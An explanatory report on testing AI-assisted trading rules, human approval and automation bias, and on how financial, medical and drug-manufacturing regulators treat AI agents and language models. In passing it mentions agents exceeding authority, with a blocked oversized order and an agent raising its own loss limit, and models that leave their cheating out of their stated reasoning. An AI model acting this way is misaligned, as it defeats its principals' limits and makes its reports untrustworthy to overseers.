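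The bmpi.dev account describes a smaller case, a strategy that switched between shares and bonds. It made 60 trades in seven years, and 40% of them were profitable. The builder then required a trend to last five days before the strategy acted on it. That left 16 trades, of which 13 (81%) were profitable, and raised the yearly return from 1.65% to 5.42%. The delay may have helped by filtering out false starts, but both results cover the same seven years, and 16 trades is a small sample. If the builder chose five days after comparing several lengths, some of the gain is luck.

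### Contests with real money

Live contests avoid the memory problem because future prices can't be in a model's training data. Nof1 organised the best-known series, Alpha Arena. In its first season, which ended on 3 November 2025, six models each received $10,000 to trade contracts on six cryptocurrencies. The contracts let them use borrowed money to bet on rising or falling prices. Every two to three minutes, each model received the same instructions and the same kinds of prices and indicators, but no news. It then chose whether to trade, in which direction, how much to stake and how much to borrow, and nobody intervened.

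The final balances in the table are those Nof1's founder published, as reported in ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*. The behaviour listed comes from Nof1's descriptions of trial runs and the early part of the season.

| Model | Final balance | Behaviour under the shared instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | Largest positions, tightest stops, highest stated confidence |
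| DeepSeek V3.1 | $10,489 | Among the loosest stops |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | Hardly ever bet on a falling price |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | Most trades; more often abandoned its own exit plan |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | Usually the fewest trades; longest holding times in trial runs |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | Lowest stated confidence |

Together the models lost about 30% of their money. (Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto* puts GPT-5's loss at 63%, slightly more than the 59% these balances imply.) The most confident model won and the least confident came last, but Nof1 found across its runs that confidence seemed unrelated to performance. The rankings also changed between runs. Qwen took the largest positions, and its win in a contest of just over two weeks could easily be luck.

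In a later series, eight models traded American technology stocks in four two-week contests, again with $10,000 each. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that only six of the 32 results were profitable and that the models lost about a third of the total capital. Under the same instructions, Grok 4.20 made 158 trades and a Qwen model made 1,418. The article also cites a blogger who tracked 11 such contests and found that every contest had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two. A reader who hears only about the winners therefore sees the best of several trials, as with the 100 variants.

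Small changes in the instructions also mattered. Nof1 at first listed prices from newest to oldest, but several models read them in the opposite order despite clear labels and misjudged the market. Using both "free collateral" and "available cash" for the same sum made the models inconsistent. If the trader rewords the prompt after validating a suggestion, the validation may no longer apply.

Wang replayed three periods of the American stock market to measure how much a single model's results vary between runs. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst of six models in 2026 were only 8.7 points apart. In 91 runs, no agent earned a statistically significant return beyond what its exposure to the market and to common investment styles explained.

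A moving-average rule similar to the trader's gained 19.0% in 2026 up to 11 November, while no model averaged more than 8.1%. The trader should not count this as validation, because the rule was the best of five textbook rules, one of which lost 6.5%. Wang's 56 shares are also in companies that are large today, which favours any rule that holds on to rising shares.

The agents were much better at following a rule than at inventing one. A line in the prompt asking for 30% cash in uncertain or falling markets cut a GPT-5.6 Luna agent's share in stocks by 30.3 percentage points, and the share fell in all six comparisons. *AlphaForgeBench* (2026) also found an advantage in separating the rule from its execution. When a model chose each trade directly, its Sharpe ratio on the same data ranged from −1 to +2 between runs. When the model wrote a strategy as code and a program carried it out, results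 were stable. A stable strategy can still lose money, but the trader can test the same strategy that will later trade.

### A signature and a check

A person still has to read the test results before approving the change, and people are prone to automation bias. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines this as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of mistake it can cause, drawing on a review of earlier research. People commit an error of commission when they follow wrong advice, for example by approving the 8% stop because the agent recommended it. They commit an error of omission when they miss a problem the system did not flag, such as a backtest that ignores trading fees.

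The bias affects AI-assisted medical diagnosis as well as older systems in aviation. Its strength seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result, so no single rate of accepting wrong advice would apply to the trader. Rewarding accuracy does not fully solve the problem, since *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found this effect even when the advice was wrong and people had an incentive to be accurate. An approval form with only "approve" and "reject" would further discourage people from admitting uncertainty, so the form should also offer "not enough evidence".

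The trader can measure how often bad suggestions get through by having a colleague slip ten faulty ones in among the real ones over several months, each with a known error such as a test on the wrong years. If the trader approves four of them, a bad suggestion has very roughly a 40% chance of getting through. At that rate, if the agent makes five bad suggestions a year, the trader would approve about two of them and add them to the rules.

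Asking the agent for a better explanation may not help. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that models' fluent writing makes their advice seem more credible. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the answer is much easier than working it out alone. A list of the trades that would have ended differently is easier to check than three paragraphs on market volatility, because a reviewer can compare the list with past prices.

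People also rely less on wrong advice if they have to decide before they see it. The trader could first look at the six stopped trades, write down a preferred stop, and state what result on the reserved years would justify a change. The software would show the agent's suggestion only after that. This takes only a few more minutes.

A signature shows who approved a change, but not whether that person did any work that could have led them to reject it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) defines overreliance as relying on an AI system without adequate verification, supervision or critical evaluation, and a reviewer can sign a form without doing any of the three adequately. The approval record should therefore include what the reviewer recalculated, the data they used and the result.

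Suppose the reserved years contain 90 purchases at $100. Thirty fell 5%, of which 18 went on to fall 8% and the other 12 recovered. The 12 that recovered and the 60 that never fell that far all ended with a gain of 10%. The agent's summary reads "share of winning trades rises from 67% to 80%", which is correct. The trader recalculates the profit as well:

| | 5% stop, 200 shares | 8% stop, 125 shares |
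|---|---|---|
| Winning trades | 60 × $2,000 = $120,000 | 72 × $1,250 = $90,000 |
| Stopped trades | 30 × −$1,000 = −$30,000 | 18 × −$1,000 = −$18,000 |
| Total | $90,000 | $72,000 |

The wider stop rescues 12 trades but earns $18,000 less. It ties up only $12,500 per purchase instead of $20,000, which would help if the trader often ran out of money for new signals. The trader has enough money on most evenings, and so rejects the suggestion and keeps version 7.

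## Financial rules on tested logic and automated execution

The trader had no legal duty to test the 8% stop, but an investment firm running the same process might have to test every version, keep the evidence and explain the software to a regulator. The firm's duties depend on the country and on details such as whether a person or a program sets the size of an order.

### What counts as algorithmic trading in the EU

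MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities markets, has special rules for trading in which a computer algorithm automatically determines any parameter of an order. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (February 2026) lists the parameters: whether to place the order, when, at what price, for how many shares, and how to manage it afterwards. The rules don't cover software that only routes an order to an exchange or processes a completed trade.

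Suppose a small investment firm in Dublin adopts the trader's process and trades with its own money. If the program only emails a dealer that Alder Tools has crossed, and the dealer reads the news, chooses the number of shares and types in the order, the firm is not trading algorithmically. If the dealer instead hands the order to software that splits it into smaller pieces to get a better price, that counts as algorithmic trading and the special rules apply. Even a firm outside those rules needs some protection against mistaken orders, and ESMA expects it to use controls such as price collars and maximum order values.

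Human approval does not exempt a trade from the rules. In the Alder Tools record, the agent requested 200 shares at no more than $100, and the trader approved the order about 35 minutes later. The order is still algorithmic because software chose the size and the price. ESMA rejects the argument that approval takes such an order outside MiFID II's definition, which refers to "limited or no human intervention". The trade would be outside the rules only if a person had determined every parameter.

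This is a sensible limit. Citigroup's trader also made the final decision on an order, and dismissed the warnings without reading them all. If clicking to approve an order were enough for an exemption, firms could add an approval step and stop testing the software behind it.

ESMA's exemption covers software that informs a trader of an opportunity and determines no parameter. It is unclear whether this covers the common case where the email reads "Alder Tools has crossed: 200 shares at $100" and the dealer types in exactly those figures. A person entered the order, but the program worked out its size and price. A firm that wants to rely on the exemption would be safer leaving the figures out of the email.

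The agent's reading of the news probably counts too, because its verdict of "not adverse" helps determine whether an order goes ahead. ESMA includes machine-learning signals that influence an algorithm's decisions, even if they don't execute anything. A firm therefore can't treat the language model as just a research tool if its verdict feeds straight into the decision table.

### Testing a strategy

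ESMA describes a trading strategy as a set of decision logic that one or more algorithms carry out to pursue a defined objective. The strategy must produce observable trading behaviour, and the firm must be able to test it and distinguish it from its other strategies. Without a common definition, some firms had counted many different activities as one strategy, while others claimed to have thousands, so supervisors struggled to compare firms or trace disorderly trading to its source. Under this definition, the Dublin firm's table for 30 shares would most naturally count as one strategy, and a separate rule for buying after sudden falls as another.

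A decision table is easy to test, and the firm can test the news verdict on labelled stories. A combined run is much harder to fit into this scheme, because the agent's decision logic doesn't exist until the run begins. ESMA does not prohibit such agents, and neither MiFID II nor its detailed technical rules specifically address AI. The firm would still have to explain how AI affects its algorithms' decisions, and its compliance staff must understand, at least in general terms, how the algorithms work.

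The required tests are meant to keep markets orderly more than to ensure profit. Firms must check that their software works properly with the exchange's systems, analyse how it behaves in different scenarios, and confirm in a stress test that it can handle twice the highest volume of the past six months. If the Dublin firm's busiest evening produced 40 messages, it would test with 80, which its system should handle easily. Firms with more complex trading may need more extensive tests. The 8% stop could pass all of these tests even though it earned $18,000 less than the 5% stop in the trader's reserved data.

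Each year, the firm must also review and validate its algorithms, strategies and controls. The risk management function is mainly responsible for this review, and senior management must approve it.

### Changes that call for new tests

A firm must retest an algorithm after every material change, which ESMA defines as one that may alter the algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance with the rules. The firm must also approve the change and keep a timestamped record of it. The briefing lists six types of change after which firms should consider retesting. The last column applies them to the trader's process.

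| Type of change | Examples in the briefing | In the trader's process |
|---|---|---|
| Decision rules | How the algorithm sets price, timing or quantity | Moving the stop from 5% to 8% |
| Execution behaviour | Order types, splitting, routing | Buying in four smaller orders |
| Scope | New instruments, venues or asset classes | Adding bonds to the 30 shares |
| Risk controls | Thresholds, kill switch, alerts | Raising the cap to $60,000 |
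| External dependencies | New providers, data feeds or access arrangements | Changing the news service |
| Adaptive capabilities | Retraining or modifying a machine-learning component | Moving to a new release of the language model |

The list is not exhaustive, and the firm has to judge whether a change is material. Rewording a prompt isn't on the list, but small wording changes affected how models traded in Nof1's contests, so a new prompt can easily meet the definition.

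Unannounced updates are harder to handle, because a firm cannot approve and timestamp a change it doesn't know about. If a supplier may change a model without changing its name, the firm needs a contract that fixes the version, or at least a scheduled test that would reveal the change.

ESMA also warns that a series of minor recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. An agent that raises the loss limit by 10% a month, as in the earlier example, creates this risk.

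### Bought-in algorithms

If the Dublin firm rents the whole process from a software company that uses an AI developer's language model, the firm remains fully and solely responsible for complying with the trading rules. ESMA expects the firm's contract to give it access to the supplier's test documents and records, and the power to suspend trading without the supplier's consent. If the firm can't meet a technical requirement itself, the supplier can promise by contract to meet it, but the firm is still responsible. The firm should also help set the order limits, because the supplier doesn't know how much risk the firm is willing to take.

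A firm can also be responsible for an order it did not generate. When one market participant's algorithm generates an order and another firm executes it, ESMA treats the executing firm as engaged in algorithmic trading. If only one of the two is an investment firm, that one is responsible for compliance. ESMA's example is an algorithm supplier outside the EU, not a private client with an AI agent. The same reasoning would put the duties on a private client's broker, but it doesn't settle how much the broker must know about the client's rule.

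### Disclosed and hidden logic in India

India regulates private clients' algorithms more directly. *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025), a circular from the country's securities regulator, SEBI, was originally due to take effect in August 2025. Brokers and software vendors asked for more time, and SEBI (2025) made the framework apply to every broker from 1 April 2026.

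The circular separates algorithms by what their users can find out about them. In a "white box" algorithm, users can see and understand the rules and could replicate them. In a "black box" algorithm, the logic is unknown to the user and cannot be replicated. A company that offers algorithms through a broker has these duties:

| | Disclosed logic (white box) | Hidden logic (black box) |
|---|---|---|
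| Before use | Exchange accepts the provider; broker obtains permission for each algorithm | The same, and the provider registers as a research analyst |
| Documentation | No research report required | A detailed research report on each algorithm |
| When the logic changes | Broker seeks the exchange's approval | Provider registers a new algorithm and maintains a new report |

The extra duties partly compensate for users being unable to inspect the algorithm's logic. A client who can read the trader's decision table can notice that row 5 has the wrong threshold. With a hidden algorithm, the client has to trust the provider, so SEBI requires a registered analyst who has set out the reasoning in a written report. However, the provider only has to confirm to the exchange that the report exists. Testing is separate from this report. Exchanges must have a written procedure for testing algorithms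 and must run simulations on all of them.

In this arrangement, the broker is the principal and the provider is its agent in the legal sense, acting on the broker's behalf. The broker alone handles clients' complaints about algorithmic trading. Every algorithmic order carries an identifier from the exchange, so the exchange can switch off one algorithm without stopping the others.

People who write their own algorithms have lighter duties. Suppose the trader lives in Mumbai and programmed the process personally. The trader must register it through the broker only if it exceeds a set number of orders per second. The National Stock Exchange of India's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* puts the threshold at ten. The trader's process allows at most 100 messages in an evening. If the trader had to register the algorithm, only the trader, a spouse, dependent children and dependent parents could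 use it.

Some rules apply below the threshold too. NSE treats every order that reaches a broker through a client's programming interface as algorithmic and requires it to carry a standard tag. The client must connect from a fixed internet address. Algorithms may not place market orders, which trade at whatever price is available. The agent's request for Alder Tools would pass because it set a maximum of $100, but the trader would have to check that the stop order was also in an acceptable form.

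Private programmers are exempt from the monthly practice sessions required of other participants. NSE's stated reason is that the client owns the logic and therefore bears the profit or loss, while the broker is responsible for risk management. This is an unusually clear official statement of the division between decision logic and execution.

### Where a language model would fall

The circular does not mention language models, so their category depends on its definitions. The trader's averages, decision table and order formula are plainly disclosed logic. The news verdict looks much more like hidden logic, because a client can read the prompt but can't see how the model gets from a headline to "not adverse", and the same headline may produce a different verdict tomorrow.

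Someone who reruns the step with the same prompt and model may not get the same result. The circular also has no category for partly disclosed strategies, so one judgement step might make the whole process count as a black box.

SEBI requires a new registration after "any change in the logic" of a hidden algorithm, which could be a severe burden for a company selling the trader's process to Indian clients. If a new release of the language model counts as such a change, and the developer replaces the model every two months, the company would need six registrations and six research reports a year. NSE also requires providers' strategies to run on the broker's servers, which is hard to reconcile with a model that runs on an AI developer's computers.

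The company could avoid most of this by having a language model draft the rules in advance, having a person test them, and publishing the finished table. Clients would then use disclosed logic, and later changes to it would need only the exchange's approval. However, no model would read the day's news, so clients would have to do that themselves.

The exemption for home-made algorithms covers investors who use "programming knowledge". A client who types "buy when the 50-day average crosses the 200-day average" into a broker's AI assistant has written the decision logic but no program. Who has to register the algorithm will depend partly on whether the client or the company behind the assistant counts as its developer.

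### The gap in American bank guidance

American bank regulators first consider what kind of calculation a bank performs. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced their 2011 guidance on managing the risks of models. They issued the new guidance as OCC Bulletin 2026-13 and Federal Reserve letter SR 26-2.

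The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* defines a "model" as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. The definition excludes simple arithmetic and any deterministic rule-based process not based on such a theory. A footnote also excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they are new and changing rapidly.

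A process can therefore fall entirely outside the guidance. Suppose a bank refunds any overdraft fee of up to $40 if the customer has had no refund in the past year. An AI agent looks up the account, applies the rule and pays the refund. The rule is deterministic and rests on no financial theory, so it isn't a model. The agent is also out of scope, even if it makes thousands of payments a day without supervision.

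The trader's process is harder to classify. The order formula is simple arithmetic. The crossing rule is deterministic, but it seems to rest on a theory that rising prices tend to keep rising, so the exclusion for theory-free rules may not cover it. But the rule is hardly complex and produces a yes or no rather than an estimate, so a bank could reasonably argue that it isn't a model either.

Excluding generative AI from the guidance can perversely give banks more detailed advice on validating a more predictable tool than a less predictable one. If the bank replaced the language model with an older statistical program that gives each headline a risk score, the guidance could apply to that step, because it covers AI that is neither generative nor agentic.

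For the models it covers, the Federal Reserve describes validating them before first use, comparing their outputs with real outcomes, and continuing to monitor them. It also describes "effective challenge", a critical review by experts who know the subject, are independent enough to be objective, and have enough influence to get the model changed. If a bank urgently needs a model before validation is complete, it can limit the model's use or watch it more closely. A bank should also validate models it buys, even when the seller keeps the code secret. These practices would all be useful for the refund agent.

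The guidance isn't binding, which limits the effect of falling outside it. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and the agencies will not criticise a bank just for departing from it. They can still act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. The Federal Reserve states that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for tools outside the guidance's scope, so the bank has to work out which controls the refund agent needs.

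OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, said that the agencies would issue a request for information "in the near future", covering in particular banks' use of generative and agentic AI. The agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December.

### How examiners have begun to fill the gap

PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reported in June that regulators had begun to ask about AI during routine examinations. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks. Their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners in September, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

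In November the OCC (2026) published a framework that its examiners may use for generative and agentic AI. It uses the term "super intelligence", following an executive order from September, but the term covers everything previously called artificial intelligence. The framework suggests classifying a system by what could happen if it fails, how much it can do by itself and how closely people oversee it, more than by its technical sophistication. A simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents.

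The refund agent is one such system. Its simple rule helps exclude it from the guidance under the April definition, but under the November framework its power to pay out money is a reason to examine it closely. The November approach suits defined processes better, because an agent using a correct table can still do damage if it reads the wrong account.

*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists what a bank may record before it deploys an agent and again after a material change. The list includes the agent's purpose, the data it may use, the actions it may take, and when a person must review or suspend it. The framework creates no enforceable standards, but it gives a bank a good idea of the questions an examiner could ask.

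### FINRA's rules apply to any technology

FINRA's rules for brokerage firms avoid the problem of definition because they are meant to be technologically neutral. They apply to an AI agent as they would to a spreadsheet or an employee with a calculator. Rule 3110 requires each firm to have a reasonably designed supervisory system tailored to its business. A brokerage firm that adopted the trader's process would have this duty even if its decision table was too simple to count as a model and its agent was new.

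However, the rule doesn't specify how many boundary tests or labelled news stories are enough. FINRA suggests testing AI tools for privacy, integrity, reliability and accuracy, and having both business and technology experts review them before approval. It also warns that agents may exceed the authority their users meant to give them. The blocked request for 2,000 shares of Alder Tools is a small example. A firm might investigate even one such request, although the cap worked.

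If the firm used a second model to check the agent's news verdicts, that model would become part of the supervisory system. FINRA suggests that the firm's written procedures then consider the second model's reliability and accuracy. The firm could start by measuring how many of the agent's known mistakes the second model catches.

### One process under four sets of rules

The table compares four businesses that use the trader's process, which includes the language model's news verdict. The business in India sells the process to private clients through a broker.

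| Situation | EU investment firm | Seller to Indian clients | Large US bank (April guidance) | US brokerage firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program sends an alert; a person sets and enters the order | Outside the algorithmic trading rules | Outside the rules for automated orders | Crossing rule might be a model | Must supervise |
| The agent drafts an order and a person approves it | Inside the rules | Inside the rules | Agent outside the guidance | Must supervise |
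| The stop moves from 5% to 8% | Probably needs new tests | Probably needs a new registration and report | Bank decides what to test | Firm decides what to test |
| A new language model replaces the old one | Probably needs new tests | May need a new registration and report | Bank decides what to test | Firm decides what to test |

An approval step therefore does little to reduce a business's formal duties, though it could lead an OCC examiner to treat the process as less risky. Replacing the language model with fixed rules makes the biggest difference in India, where it could turn a hidden algorithm into a disclosed one. In the EU, it would make testing easier, but the process would remain algorithmic trading.

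Private traders who build their own process have far fewer duties. The EU's testing rules and FINRA's supervision rules apply to firms, and the bank guidance applies to banks. India's rules cover private traders, but those who send fewer than ten orders a second need no registration, even if their trading rule has never been backtested.

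## Rules in medicine and drug manufacturing

Under the EU's trading rules, having a person approve each order does not by itself exempt a process from regulation. American law on medical software gives more weight to human review. A program that recommends a diagnosis or treatment can avoid regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, a clinician can check the reasons for its advice.

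### Four conditions for clinical software

Congress created this exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Software has to meet all four conditions to qualify. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, interprets the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is nonbinding guidance.

| Condition | Example that meets it | Example that fails |
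|---|---|---|
| It does not analyse medical images, or signals or patterns from tests and sensors | Using one blood glucose result from a laboratory | Using readings from a continuous glucose monitor |
| It displays, analyses or prints medical information | Using the diagnosis in a patient's record | Using a measurement with no accepted relevance to care |
| It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional | A ranked list of arthritis treatments for a doctor | Advice given directly to a patient |
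| The professional can independently review the basis of the recommendation | Naming the guideline and showing how the patient fits it | An alarm for a stroke, which leaves no time for review |

The fourth condition is meant to ensure that clinicians rely mainly on their own judgement. The FDA therefore recommends that the software show which facts it used and which were missing. It should also explain in plain language how the method works, what data the developers used and how well the method performed in clinical studies.

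One of the FDA's examples shows how demanding this requirement is. A program suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, using the patient's record and the radiologist's report. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinics. The clinician has plenty of time to consider the options. The program still counts as a device because it doesn't adequately show which information it uses or which variables most influenced its suggestions. The clinician also can't tell whether the developers kept the test cases separate from the training cases.

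### What changed in January 2026

Under the FDA's previous guidance, from 2022, software had to list several options even when only one made sense. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against a program that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. For example, a program may recommend a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics.

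The FDA still considers such a program a device under the law, and it could start enforcing the rules again. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, goes further than the FDA's text by describing single-recommendation software as potentially outside the definition of a device. Another law firm, Covington, points out that the guidance doesn't explain how a developer should decide that only one option is appropriate. If three antibiotics would be reasonable and the program displays one, the clinician may not realise there was a choice.

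The FDA also moved its objection to time-critical software from the third condition to the fourth, reasoning that a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. The new policy can benefit a program that estimates future risk of heart disease, but not one that predicts a heart attack within 24 hours. Covington considers the practical effect small, and the FDA still doesn't define "time-critical".

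Cooley objects that physicians make urgent decisions all the time, and that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single aeronautics article from 2004. That is weak support, but later research has found the same bias in AI-assisted diagnosis. The FDA's argument about time doesn't depend on the article, because a doctor with two minutes to treat a stroke can't read a validation study.

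### Whether a model's stated reasons are its real basis

According to Covington, the guidance does not directly address generative AI, such as chatbots for clinicians. A language model can easily write a paragraph of reasons for any recommendation, so it might seem to meet the fourth condition.

Suppose a model recommends the blood pressure drug amlodipine instead of lisinopril, with the explanation that the patient's potassium is high and lisinopril can raise it further. A doctor can check the potassium result and the claim about lisinopril. If both are correct, the doctor has a good reason to prefer amlodipine, but still doesn't know whether the potassium result influenced the model. The model might have recommended amlodipine to almost anyone.

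*Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026; GMP is good manufacturing practice) argues that asking a model to explain itself only produces more output, which may not describe the computation behind the answer. This is an industry author's argument, not an experimental result, but it fits two results described earlier: many verdicts on compliance questions stayed the same without the rule, and models often left their cheating out of their written reasoning.

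For a single patient, the real cause of the model's suggestion may not matter if the stated reasons are sufficient, because the doctor can then decide on those reasons, as the law intends. This fails when the reasons fit several drugs equally well, or when the model leaves something out. If it overlooked a kidney disease diagnosis, its explanation won't mention the disease, and the doctor will find it only by reading the record. The mammogram example suggests that a convincing justification is not enough for the FDA, because the clinician should know which variables influenced the suggestion.

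A developer can test the reasons a model gives by changing the facts they mention. Suppose 100 recommendations of amlodipine cite high potassium. The developer changes each potassium result to normal and runs each case several times, because the output varies. If the model still recommends amlodipine in 65 cases, the potassium result was not decisive in those, although it may have been one of several sufficient reasons. The test measures how far the model's explanations can be trusted in general, but it doesn't show a doctor why the model made a particular recommendation.

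A more reliable design limits the model to finding facts in the record and uses a decision table to select the options. The screen can then show the table row that determined the selection and the sentence from which the model took each fact. The doctor still has to check that the model read the record correctly and missed nothing important.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions, with a plan to reduce physicians' involvement in stages. The Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. Utah waived the requirements, and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. If the system renews a prescription without a clinician, it makes no recommendation to a health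 professional, so it seems to fail the third condition.

The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. The system may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new treatment or change an old one. Most of the process consists of conditions that a program could check:

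| Step | Condition for continuing | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and label | The name on a photographed pill bottle or label matches the patient's verified identity, and the system can read the drug and dose | The system declines and gives a support address |
| Drug list | The drug is one of 192 on the list | No renewal by the system |
| Record of dispensed prescriptions | No newer prescription with a different dose or schedule | Refer to a physician |
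| Medical questions | The answers on side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent illness fit clinical guidelines | Refer to a physician |

The last row contains the judgement step. The agreement requires the system to refer cases that exceed "predetermined safety thresholds", contain conflicting information or suggest a complication from the drug, but it doesn't list the thresholds. Patients can also ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can refer any renewal to one.

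The list includes common drugs for blood pressure, cholesterol, depression and contraception. The office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) explains that the list excludes controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion is not entirely clear-cut, because the list includes the diabetes drug metformin, for which the memorandum names kidney tests as relevant.

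Physicians review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients they review every decision afterwards, and from then on they check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The first stage is short for a list of 192 drugs, averaging little more than one patient per drug. Even if none of the 250 patients came to serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could plausibly be as high as about 1.2%, by the rule of three.

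The early results are encouraging but limited. According to TechTarget, a technology news site, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the rest to a physician. *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026) reports that reviewing physicians agreed with the system in 91% of cases, or 97% after a second review. If those rates apply to the recommended renewals, physicians initially disagreed with six or seven renewals per 100 requests, and with about two after the second review.

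The second figure is probably too favourable. The state says the further review covered cases where the physician and the system disagreed, so that review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. If both made the same mistake, the case would count as a success. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample from the first five months was small and that Doctronic's own physicians reviewed it. The state has begun an independent review.

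After about three months, the office reported on its page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it knew of no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the disagreements as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses. The office did not yet have strong evidence that patients benefited.

Physicians' groups object to the plan to reduce review. The American College of Physicians argues that a renewal request can help reveal a worsening illness or a complication from the drug. In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing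 every renewal, which answers the objection only for the first stage.

The more serious problem is that the record of dispensed prescriptions the system consults contains no laboratory results, blood pressure readings or new diagnoses. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy points out that Utah pharmacists can already give emergency refills based on the dispensing record alone. But it concedes that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which the pilot covers. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their health records but not require it, partly because about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider.

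The office also proposed stricter rules for the riskier drugs. It wanted to remove flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, from the list. Before renewing the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban or the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel, the system would ask about unusual bruising, recent aspirin use, planned surgery and other specific warning signs. Any "yes" would send the case to a physician. A row in a decision table would replace part of the judgement step, and a tester could check that row with one invented patient for each question.

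### Draft Annex 22

Drug factories in the EU must follow good manufacturing practice (GMP) rules, and regulators have drafted an addition on AI that is much stricter than Utah's agreement. The draft, PIC/S's *Annex 22*, is a six-page text by inspectors from the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and PIC/S, an international network of medicines inspectorates. The European Commission opened it for public consultation on 7 July 2025, according to RAPS's *European Commission proposes on updated GMP guidelines for AI*.

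The draft covers machine-learning models that a factory uses in "critical" applications, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. These models must be deterministic and must not keep learning during use. Factories should not use generative AI, including language models, in critical applications. If they use it in other applications, qualified staff must make sure that its output is suitable.

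The draft excludes language models by name, so freezing one and removing the random choice of words would probably not make it acceptable. A factory therefore could not let a language model decide whether to release a batch of medicine, even if it could only answer "release", "hold" or "unclear".

If a language model only drafts a decision table for releasing batches, and staff test the table and run it as an ordinary program, Annex 22 probably wouldn't apply to the table, because it is explicitly programmed. The existing annex on computerised systems would still apply.

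### Test data and human review

Suppose a camera system accepts or rejects glass vials. Under the draft, the factory must first describe the vials and defects the system will encounter, including rare ones, and divide them into subgroups such as hairline cracks and chipped rims. It must set a pass mark before testing, and the system must do at least as well as the process it replaces. If human inspectors catch 97% of hairline cracks, the system must catch at least 97% too.

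The test set must be large enough to show this with adequate statistical confidence, both overall and for each subgroup. A test with 100 cracked vials is too small, for the same reason 100 adverse stories were too few for the trader. Several experts may have to confirm the label on each vial. The draft also discourages using generative AI to create test cases or labels.

The model's developers must never have had access to the test data. Software has to restrict access and log it, and no copies may exist elsewhere. The factory must record how many times it has used the data, which would reveal whether somebody had tried many versions and kept the one that scored best by chance. If a small firm can't keep its developers and testers apart, anyone who may have seen the test data can work on the model only alongside a colleague who has not.

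A factory may test a model less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision, but it must then monitor that person's training and performance as it would for any other manual task. It must also keep records of the reviews. Depending on the risk, the person may have to check every output. Monitoring performance is stricter than requiring only a signature, because it can show whether an inspector approves defective vials that an inspection camera has passed.

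### Objections, and the draft's status

ISPE (2025), an international society of pharmaceutical engineers, asked the regulators to allow generative and continuously learning models in critical applications where a company can justify the risk. It also objected that the draft sorts all uses into critical and non-critical, although risk is a matter of degree, and that it does not define "direct impact". It wanted automated monitoring to select unusual outputs for people to review, instead of having people check every output.

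The complaint about definitions is persuasive, because a company can't tell whether a model that summarises fault reports for the person who releases a batch has a direct or an indirect impact. The proposal on monitoring is weaker, since software can flag unusual outputs but a language model's mistakes often look normal.

Drapeau argues that a drug company can't inspect a language model's training data, so it can't prove, as the draft requires, that the test cases are new to the model. The company also may not learn when the supplier changes the model. Drapeau considers these problems harder than variable output, because drug companies already manage variable laboratory tests and people.

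That last problem has a partial solution, because the draft accepts test data captured after training is complete. A factory's own confidential records from later months can't have been in the training text. Older documents might be nearly identical to the new ones, though, and each new version of the model needs test data captured after its own training, as in the trader's case.

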